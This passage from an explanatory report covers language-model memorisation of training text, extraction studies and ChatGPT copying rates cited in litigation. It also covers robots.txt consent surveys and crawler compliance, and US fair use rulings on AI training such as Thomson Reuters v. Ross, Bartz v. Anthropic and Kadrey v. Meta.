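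The percentages are a poor guide to how much of a typical page a model retains, because the sample contained so many duplicates. A good model might also complete some passages that were not in its training data, so the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, and most of the difference must be due to memorization.

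### What deduplication changed

If repetition causes much of the memorisation, removing duplicates should reduce it. Lee and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 before and after deduplication. They then had the models generate text without giving them the start of any training passage. More than 1% of the tokens from the model trained on the original corpus belonged to passages copied from that corpus. Deduplication cut that rate about tenfold.

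The models trained on deduplicated text were no worse at predicting unseen text, and in some tests their perplexity was up to 10% lower. Developers therefore had their own reason to remove duplicates, a step that also protected writers.

Deduplication does not fully prevent memorisation. Carlini and colleagues found some memorisation even of passages with just a few copies. Developers also repeat some text on purpose, by keeping copies of a page from different crawls, as in FineWeb, or by making several passes over their best sources. Both practices presumably increase memorisation. Differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much any single document can influence a model, does little to prevent memorisation of much-copied passages because they appear in many documents.

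### Whole books

Average rates can hide how much of a particular work a model retains. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books from the pirated collection Books3. They picked 100 at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They calculated each book's coverage, the share of its text that lies in at least one 50-token passage the model would reproduce with a given probability.

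| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% probability | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
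| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96% of the *Harry Potter* book, and the researchers got it to reproduce nearly the whole text. The model retained almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel in the same collection by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Results for most of the 200 books were closer to those for *Sandman Slim*. The researchers could extract only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3 from Llama 3.1 70B, although the model retained a few famous books almost completely.

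Models probably memorise more of famous books because people quote them across the web. The seven largest models, from four companies, had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that many websites repeat. A novelist therefore can't prevent memorisation just by keeping her book out of a corpus if readers have posted passages from it online. Newspapers that opt out have the same problem when other sites republish their articles.

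How much a model retains also depends on its developer's choices. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered 4% and 6%. Newer Meta models usually retained more than older ones of similar size. Cooper and colleagues can't fully explain why a model memorises one passage and not another. A Munich court has considered, in a case about song lyrics, whether a model that retains a work legally counts as a copy of it.

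All 14 models simply continue a text and lack the safeguards of a commercial chatbot. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports later tests of four commercial models. Researchers could extract text from books in some cases, but the results differed between models.

### Copying in ordinary conversations

These tests measure what a model can reproduce, but a writer may care more about how often it does so in normal use. The largest counts come from the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other news publishers brought against OpenAI. In a brief filed in October 2026, the company said its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the sample was random, the true rate is likely between about 0.8 and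 1.8 per million, allowing only for sampling error.

OpenAI had given more detail in September, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the memorandum, the publishers' own experts found rates of 1.1 per million for the *Times* and the Daily News papers, 0.2 for Ziff Davis, 0.08 for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.02 for *The Intercept*. These rates add up to 1.4, close to OpenAI's figure, as expected if each expert searched only for their own client's articles. The longest copied passages had 29 and 43 words.

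In a separate brief on books, OpenAI (2026) reported 14 cases, the longest 122 words, in the same 20 million conversations. The book authors' side found 31 in a sample of 108 million, an even lower rate.

This evidence comes from a company defending itself, and the publishers dispute the sample. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, replaced more than 1.7 million of those chosen for the sample, and at first supplied a version with 19 billion redactions. They also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. Such a shortage matters for their case but less for memorisation, since a model can copy from a page it has just opened without having memorised it.

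The motion was still pending in September, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The judge had also not yet decided whether the training was fair use on 11 November, when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

The publishers had expected to find more. In July 2025 they and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sampled conversations, or 10 to 60 per million, would contain relevant material, according to a letter to the court from OpenAI (2025). However, "relevant" covers more than word-for-word copying. Even the lower rate of 1.2 per million would mean about 1,200 copied passages in every billion conversations, and OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models.

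### Why the figures are so far apart

It may seem odd that one model can hold nearly all of a novel while another copies a news article about once in a million conversations. But the two figures count different things. Coverage is a share of one book, measured under conditions that favour extraction. OpenAI's rate is a share of all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with any news article. Roughly,

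rate of copying = share of conversations that lead towards a memorised passage × chance that the model continues it word for word × chance that the safeguards let it through.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one conversation in 10,000 leads towards a passage from the training text, the model continues the passage 12% of the time, and safeguards miss one in ten of those cases. The model would then reproduce training text in 1.2 of every million conversations. A model may therefore rarely reproduce training text even if it has memorised a great deal of it.

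In a memorisation test, researchers prompt the model with the exact words that precede a passage in its training data, which few users would have. Carlini and colleagues cite a report that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, rarely copied code in normal use and did so mostly when the user had already entered a long, very similar excerpt.

Commercial services also try to prevent copying. OpenAI calls duplication one of the most significant causes of memorisation. It says it has deduplicated its training text since at least GPT-2, and for later models also looked for often-quoted phrases, such as book passages that appear in many reviews. It trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and checks their output against a list of passages they are prone to repeat.

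Experts on both sides also ran worst-case tests on OpenAI's models. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts made more than 250 million attempts and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, obtaining on average less than 4.4% of the text of those articles. If the articles were of similar length, that is at most about 0.1% of all the text. The longest excerpt that the authors' expert obtained from any book was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the novel. Cooper's team got far more from Llama, but the models, works and safeguards all differed, so these results don't show which company's models retain more.

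OpenAI's expert also submitted requests about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in 68,000 outputs. Apparently, just asking about an article rarely produces its text. But 68,000 outputs are too few to confirm a rate as low as 1.2 per million, because the expected number of cases at that rate is only 0.08.

### What a failed extraction leaves open

A failed extraction test doesn't prove that a developer left a book out of the training text. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, which contained *Sandman Slim*, but the novel is almost impossible to extract from them. Results also depend on how much text researchers include in the prompt. Coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when Cooper's team supplied 800 tokens of preceding text instead of 50. Carlini and colleagues knew of no way to find a model's less obvious memorised passages without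 prompting it with long stretches of the training text, which outsiders usually lack for a commercial model.

A successful test is stronger evidence than a failed one, but it doesn't always identify the source. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet the model could complete four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were quotations that appear widely on the web, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. A long passage of distinctive prose that nobody quotes would be much better evidence that the developer had the book itself.

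Exact matching also misses close paraphrases and passages in which the model changes one word. None of these tests can measure consent. Meta used all of *Harry Potter* and all of *Sandman Slim*. The model retained almost none of *Sandman Slim*, but Meta still used the novel without Kadrey's permission.

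## Surveys of what websites allow

No developer could ask the writers of billions of web pages for permission. To measure consent on that scale, researchers read the instructions that site owners leave for software, mostly in robots.txt files.

### How robots.txt works

A robots.txt file is plain text at a fixed address on a website, such as example.com/robots.txt. This one has three lines:

```
# Search engines are welcome, AI training is not
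User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line is a comment for human readers, and crawlers ignore it. The second names GPTBot, the crawler that collects training text for OpenAI. The third bars it from every page, because a single slash stands for the whole site. No rule applies to Googlebot, Google's search crawler, or to any other company's AI crawler, so they may fetch everything regardless of the comment.

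Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* how a crawler should read longer files under the 2022 standard. The crawler looks for the group of rules that best matches its name. A group headed by an asterisk applies only to crawlers without a group of their own. If two rules in a group conflict, the crawler follows the one with the longer path, so a site owner can block /archive/ but still allow /archive/free/. If the site has no such file, the crawler may fetch everything.

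The robots.txt protocol dates from the 1990s, when it helped keep crawlers from overloading servers or getting stuck in endless calendar pages. According to the standard, its rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a program that ignores the file can still fetch the pages it disallows.

### Why it expresses consent poorly

Only the person who runs a website can edit the file, so a novelist on Smashwords or a contributor to Stack Exchange has no say in it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) raises this problem about rights holders in general.

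The file also names crawlers instead of uses, so an owner who objects to AI training has to know what every developer calls its crawler. Some developers make this easier by using separate names for separate purposes. OpenAI has GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for opening a page that a user asks about. Owners can block Google-Extended to limit how Google's AI models use their pages, without affecting what Googlebot fetches. But Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, complained in a 2025 lawsuit that it could not keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries and still appear normally in search results, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026).

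A website's refusal to be crawled affects only later visits. C4 came from a crawl in April 2019, and OpenAI announced GPTBot in the summer of 2023, so even an owner who blocked GPTBot that day did so four years after C4's pages were collected. Fan's team found that a refusal also doesn't cover copies on other sites.

### The rise in refusals after 2023

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced how site owners' instructions changed on the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, 3,950 in total without duplicates, and added a random 10,000 of the 10.1 million domains that all three corpora share. For these sites, they collected monthly Internet Archive copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

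The survey counted a site's text as restricted if robots.txt barred at least one of seven organisations' crawlers from the whole site, even if it allowed the other six. The organisations were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

| Text | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text in the three corpora | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Text from the largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
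| News text from the largest sites | 3% | nearly 45% |

In C4 alone, restrictions covered about 5% of the whole corpus in 2024 and more than 28% of the text from its largest sites. The overall share is low because most of the web consists of small sites run by companies, clubs and individuals, and few of them had blocked crawlers. Only 3.4% of the randomly sampled sites had a restrictive robots.txt.

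The increase began right after OpenAI and Google introduced names for their AI crawlers. Some of it probably came from site owners who had objected for years and could now block the crawlers by name, so opinion may have changed more gradually than blocking did. Most of the sites that moved to a full block had already closed some of their pages to crawlers.

Site owners also blocked some crawlers far more than others. The largest sites in C4 barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of their text, Anthropic's and Common Crawl's from 13.3% each, and Meta's from 4.1%. Many owners had probably never heard of Meta's crawler, so these figures are a poor measure of which companies they were willing to supply. Owners of 4.5% of sites mistakenly blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic said were not its crawlers, and did not block its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

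Terms of service, the legal conditions that a site publishes for its visitors, can make distinctions that robots.txt can't, such as allowing search engines but forbidding commercial use. Longpre and colleagues used software to classify these terms and estimated that about 45% of C4 came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, compared with the 5% under a robots.txt block. The 45% figure is rough, and a table in the same paper gives 43.2%, plus or minus 15.2 points, but even the bottom of that range is more than five times the robots.txt figure.

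A site's terms don't necessarily reflect what its owner thinks. Clauses that mention generative AI became common only in 2024, so many older clauses were presumably aimed at copying in general. Crawlers mostly don't read the terms. Images are also collected from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined a large set of captioned images gathered through Common Crawl and found that such sites supplied 60% of the samples from the set's 50 biggest sources.

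### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Later surveys mostly count websites instead of tokens, so their results can't directly extend Longpre's trend. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most popular websites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compares reputable news sites with misinformation sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) comes from a company that sells scraping services. Mehri and colleagues drew a random sample of software and finance startups.

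| Sites | Date | Share that block |
|---|---|---|
| Top million websites | August–September 2025 | 10.6% (GPTBot) |
| Top thousand websites | August–September 2025 | 25.2% (GPTBot) |
| 3,369 reputable news sites | May 2025 | 60.0% (at least one AI crawler) |
| 710 misinformation sites | May 2025 | 9.1% (at least one AI crawler) |
| Popular sites, Zyte's count | 2026 | 12.7% (AI crawlers, by name) |
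| 569 startup sites | October 2026 | 3.2% (at least one AI training crawler) |

Sites that sell what they publish refuse crawlers most often. A developer who obeys robots.txt therefore loses reputable news much faster than misinformation, and must use filters to correct the imbalance.

Startups want as many readers as they can get, both human and automated. In Mehri's sample, 98 robots.txt files named GPTBot, but only 11 of those blocked it from any of the six pages tested, so a file that mentions an AI crawler usually allows it. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, though they fixed their counting rules before collecting the sample.

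Zyte's figure depends on what counts as a refusal. Another 27.2% of its sites use an asterisk in robots.txt to block all crawlers by default, which would bring the total to about 40%. Many of these sites presumably make exceptions for search engines, because a site that blocked every crawler would disappear from search results. It is hard to say how many of the owners had AI in mind.

Sometimes the site owner did not write the refusal. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) identifies three hosting and shop platforms, Shoptet, IdoSell and PixelX, that put an AI opt-out in their customers' files by default. Squarespace and the network company Cloudflare offer one that owners can switch on. A survey can therefore count a shop as refusing even if its owner has never thought about language models. Surveys can also miss refusals, since some sites block crawlers with a firewall and leave robots.txt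 unchanged. Mehri and colleagues had to count seven sites as open although the sites' servers had rejected the researchers' own request, possibly because of a firewall.

### Whether crawlers obey

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test on a busy website at the researchers' institution, Duke University. They started with a permissive robots.txt, then tried three stricter versions for two weeks each. The first set a 30-second delay between page requests, the second allowed access to only one section of the site, and the third disallowed the whole site. Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two. Under the full ban, crawlers were allowed to fetch only robots.txt itself, so the researchers measured each crawler's compliance as the share of its requests that went to that file.

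| Crawler | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one section | Obeyed the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Applebot | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

The first column means little, because many crawlers were already that slow before they were asked to slow down. GPTBot's odd record may have come from checking robots.txt too rarely and so following old rules after they had changed.

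Applebot's score is harder to explain, because Apple promises to respect robots.txt and Applebot did so in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a six-month test on other websites. Some of the visitors at Duke may not have been Apple's. Any program can call itself Applebot, and Kim and colleagues found signs of such impersonation among otherwise well-behaved crawlers. Programs that give no name did even worse. Browsers running without a screen, a common disguise for scrapers, obeyed the full ban 1.1% of the time.

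In the 2024 test, seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited unprompted obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider read the file but crawled anyway. The test also covered 23 crawlers belonging to smaller AI assistants, 20 of which never opened the file.

Industry figures cover more sites but come from an interested party. TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. According to PPC Land, TollBit found that roughly 15% of AI page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages that were off limits in the first half of 2026. Those agents open pages to answer a user's question and do not collect training text. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers seem to respect a complete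 ban fairly reliably, but a developer can still get a site's text from an old Common Crawl archive without crawling the site.

### The dispute over Common Crawl

Reisner's investigation in November 2025 left open how subscriber-only articles had reached Common Crawl's archive and what the organization does when a publisher wants them removed.

Reisner reported that many news sites send the whole article to the browser, then run a program that hides it from people who haven't paid. A crawler that doesn't run the program receives the full text without logging in. Common Crawl's denial that it goes behind paywalls can therefore be accurate even though its archive contains these articles.

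Reisner suggested that Common Crawl was lying to publishers about removing their articles. Its search tool could return "no captures" for a site whose articles were still in the archive files. Common Crawl replied that this result reflects how it builds the index and was never meant as legal confirmation that the pages were gone. It said it had cooperated with the *New York Times* and the Danish Rights Alliance as far as was technically possible, and had never claimed that removal was instant or complete. Still, a publisher who checked the search tool could easily have concluded, wrongly, that its articles were gone.

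In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, sent Common Crawl a letter on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The Alliance wanted Common Crawl to prohibit AI use in its terms, delete articles on request, and add a warning to its public registry of sites that have opted out. That registry now includes the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and, under the Alliance's entry, more than 900 news sites.

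In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete the ones it had. The trade body's lawyers argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime" (Tobitt 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). They also alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed a removal, then said much later that the technical costs had prevented it. Common Crawl's director declined to comment on the letter. Even a full deletion would not remove the copies that developers have already downloaded, as with Books3.

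### New signals, blocks and tolls

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is trying to let owners refer to uses instead of crawlers. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, propose two categories, AI model training and search. An owner who welcomed search engines but not training would write

train-ai=n, search=y

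and would no longer need a list of crawler names. If two statements about the same page conflict, the stricter one applies. If there is no statement, the preference is "unknown", and the draft leaves developers to decide what to do about that. It also leaves them to decide whether to follow a preference at all.

The IETF group has struggled to agree on even this modest proposal. According to notes from a March 2026 meeting, an earlier draft had failed to win agreement and the chairs were removing the disputed terms. The group had planned a proposed standard for August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, but the draft of 19 August still carried a notice that it did not reflect consensus.

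Cloudflare already has its own version, a Content-Signal line in robots.txt with separate settings for search, for AI training and for feeding pages to a model as it answers. Mehri and colleagues found the line on 26 of the 569 startup sites they surveyed.

In July 2025 Cloudflare also began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly added sites unless the owner let them in. Cloudflare can enforce this block because its servers sit between a site and its visitors and can refuse to send a page. At the same time, the company started testing pay per crawl, which answers a crawler's request with a price and sends the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. That September, a group of publishers and web companies launched Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a site link from robots.txt to machine-readable licence terms. These terms can include a fee for each crawl or for each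 answer that draws on a page.

Websites can block or charge only the crawlers that their servers recognise. Many scrapers are indistinguishable from human visitors, as Digiday points out, so the companies that identify themselves honestly are the most likely to be charged.

### Who gets paid

By November 2026, Press Gazette had listed more than 40 agreements between AI companies and news publishers or picture agencies. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, has the largest reported agreements, worth more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI and up to $50 million a year from Meta. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering other news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. Forums also sell text, and Google's agreement with Reddit is reportedly worth $60 million a year, according to Leidig and Hyde in *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*.

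Some of this money pays for uses other than training. Many of the agreements let a chatbot look up and cite current articles, and some pay by use. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, set aside $42.5 million to share among publishers according to how often its users and software draw on their articles. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options* said that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. A local paper or a blogger has little chance of such an offer.

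Authors are even less likely to be paid. The agreements pay companies, and Leidig and Hyde, who are journalists themselves, complain that many reporters are still short of money despite them. Google is paying for posts written by Reddit's users, but the money goes to Reddit. There is little systematic evidence on how much publishers pass on to authors, so some may receive a share.

Licensing also makes the surveys harder to interpret. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* describes news sites that blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one, whose owner had bought a licence. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI and has a deal with Amazon. CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 after the two failed to agree on terms, and said there was "no free option". Publishers like these may block crawlers in robots.txt as an opening position in a negotiation, and surveys can't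 show whether a block is that or a refusal at any price.

There is little good evidence of what writers want. The Authors Guild in the United States and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society in Britain have both polled their members, and large majorities wanted to be asked and paid. Members chose whether to respond, and those angry about AI were probably more likely to do so. The polls are still a fair guide to professional authors' views, but a poor guide to those of most people who write on the web, who belong to no writers' organisation.

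### Whether open publication implies permission

The case for implied permission can be made more carefully than Common Crawl's director made it to Reisner. The owner of a public web page has set it up to be sent to anyone who requests it, and for decades many of those requests have come from machines. Search engines copy whole pages to index them, and most owners welcome this. Owners who objected could have used robots.txt, a password or a paywall. On this view, an owner who used none of these has accepted reading by machine, and training is another form of it.

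Longpre and colleagues reply that people did not create web content to train AI. A site owner who let a search engine crawl a page in 2010 expected readers in return, because search results link back to the page. A model trained on the page may answer a reader's question without sending anyone there. The owner could hardly have refused this use before GPTBot existed, and the page's author often had no control over the site's robots.txt.

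Permission to index a page is weak evidence of permission to train on it, at least among site owners who have expressed a view. Of the sites that barred at least one of the crawlers in Longpre's survey, 91.5% barred OpenAI's and only 17.1% barred Google's search crawler. Most of these owners were willing to have their pages crawled for search but not for AI training.

Most websites still have no rule about AI, which is hard to interpret because their owners may approve, object, not care or never have heard of robots.txt. Developers who treat the absence of a rule as permission can use nearly the whole web, while those who require a licence are left with something closer to the Common Pile. This choice therefore affects far more text than all the refusals that surveys have counted. Longpre and colleagues deliberately took no position on whether a missing restriction implies consent.

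## American court rulings on copying text for training

In the United States, a developer may not need the copyright owner's consent to copy text for training. Copying a protected work without permission normally infringes copyright, but fair use is legal even if the owner objects. Judges had allowed fair use for more than a century before Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976.

### The four factors

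Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) list the four factors that the Act tells judges to consider:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the copied work. It is easier to defend copying a factual work than a novel.
3. How much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was.
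4. The likely effect on the market for the work.

Courts weigh the four fair use factors without a formula, and most arguments about training concern the first and the fourth. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it gives the copied material a new purpose or character. The Supreme Court made this harder to show in 2023, in a case about a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine. The justices decided that both pictures served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, so the foundation needed a justification for the copying beyond Warhol's distinctive style.

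The fourth factor can become circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee. If judges counted every lost fee, the factor would always favour the owner, so they usually count only fees in a market that exists or is likely to develop. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because Texaco could have bought photocopying licences from a clearing house. The licences that AI companies have bought from publishers are therefore also evidence in court that such a market exists.

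### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

An American appeals court first ruled on copying for AI training in September 2026, in a case about a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of points of law, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence, a start-up founded by three University of Toronto students, built a competing search engine. Lawyers typed in questions, and the software returned passages from about ten million opinions without generating any text of its own.

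Ross hired a contractor that produced about 25,000 memos to teach the software which passages answer a question. Each memo had one legal question and four to six passages, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore used the judgement of Westlaw's editors about which passage matched which point of law, as well as their wording.

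In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a Delaware trial court, largely left the question of fair use for trial. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Ross's expert had helped identify them by listing 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the opinions.

Ross's best argument was that its customers never saw a headnote. Courts had earlier excused programmers who copied software as an intermediate step towards a new product. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Bibas replied that those programmers had copied functional code and needed to do so to innovate, while Ross had copied prose it did not need. He also found harm to Westlaw's research business and to Thomson Reuters' ability to sell its data for training.

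On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives had hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms had switched. Ross had already closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

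*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reviews the court's reasoning on each fair use factor. The judges accepted that copying headnotes only for training was arguably a slightly different use. But Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions, and the judges held that convenience does not justify copying. The second factor slightly favoured Ross because headnotes are published and largely factual. The fourth factor went against Ross because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

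On the third factor, Ross argued that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,400, ten times the number in the judgment, so Ross was presumably counting every headnote it was accused of copying. The appeal judges answered that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross did not need to take any. Bibas had decided this factor for Ross because its product never showed headnotes to the public, so the appeal left Ross with an even weaker case.

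Authors Alliance (2025), which speaks for writers who want their work to circulate widely, filed a brief for Ross in the appeal, and Copyright Alliance (2025), which speaks for copyright owners, filed one for Thomson Reuters. They also disagree about the result. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen objects that the judges got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. The merger rule denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express the underlying idea. The rule could plausibly apply to headnotes, since two editors who accurately summarise the same legal rule in one sentence will often choose similar words.

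Madigan (2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's view in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The court's method gives this view some support, because the judges looked past the training step to the purpose of the finished product, and a chatbot that tells people the news could do badly on that test. The facts support it less, because Ross copied Westlaw's work to replace Westlaw and its system generated no text. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, though lawyers expect others to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

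The Third Circuit does accept some fair use arguments. Earlier in 2026 it sided with UpCodes, which posts building standards online once governments have adopted them as law, as Reed Smith's *When standards become law fair use kicks in* explains. Ross has said it intends to ask the Supreme Court to review its own case, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

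### Bartz v. Anthropic

Two rulings from June 2025 concern generative models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, including those in the Books3 dataset, in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files from both sources in a permanent central library, from which it chose training texts.

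Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled that training Claude on the writers' books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He compared the models to a reader who studies books in order to write something different. The writers had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books, and Alsup said they would have had a different case if it had. He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a file and had not distributed the files.

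Alsup ruled against Anthropic over the pirated library. In his view, building a permanent collection was a separate use, and later training on some of the books could not excuse it. Anthropic could have bought the books, and it kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. He ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

A trial would have been extremely risky for Anthropic, because Alsup let the case go ahead on behalf of all eligible owners of books in two of the pirate libraries. American law allows owners who registered their copyright in time to claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These damages normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 480,000 works that eventually qualified, the total would be between $360 million and $72 billion.

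In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that month. The payment comes to about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees, far more than a second-hand copy would have cost, and authors often have to share it with their publishers. The settlement was over how Anthropic had acquired the books. Anthropic had already won on training, so the sum is not the price of training data, though people sometimes cite it as that. The settlement gave Anthropic no licence for future training and left owners free to sue over Claude's output.

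### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria also ruled for a developer but disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria found the training highly transformative. He treated the downloads as a step towards training instead of a separate use, so Meta's reliance on pirate sites did not decide the case.

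Chhabria rejected both of the plaintiffs' arguments about the market. They argued that Llama could reproduce their work, but Meta's expert could get no more than about 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts designed to extract text. They also claimed to have lost licence fees for training, which Chhabria dismissed as circular. The first argument might have gone better for other plaintiffs, because Cooper's team found that Llama 3.1 70B had retained almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, whose author was not in the case.

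Chhabria then described a third argument, called market dilution, that he thought would often win. A model trained on books can produce enormous numbers of new books that compete with the originals without copying a sentence from them. If AI-written romances took a fifth of romance sales, for example, human writers would lose those sales even though nobody had copied their plots. Chhabria expected the effect to be smaller for famous authors, whose readers want their books in particular.

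Alsup had dismissed a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint about schools teaching children to write well. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little time or effort.

Dilution would be hard to prove. An author would have to show that AI-generated books had taken sales, and probably also that those books would not have been good enough to sell without training on protected books. If a model trained only on out-of-copyright novels could write equally popular romances, the unlicensed copying would not have caused the loss. Training experiments have so far produced little evidence on this, since even the Norwegian project that used copyrighted fiction did not test storytelling.

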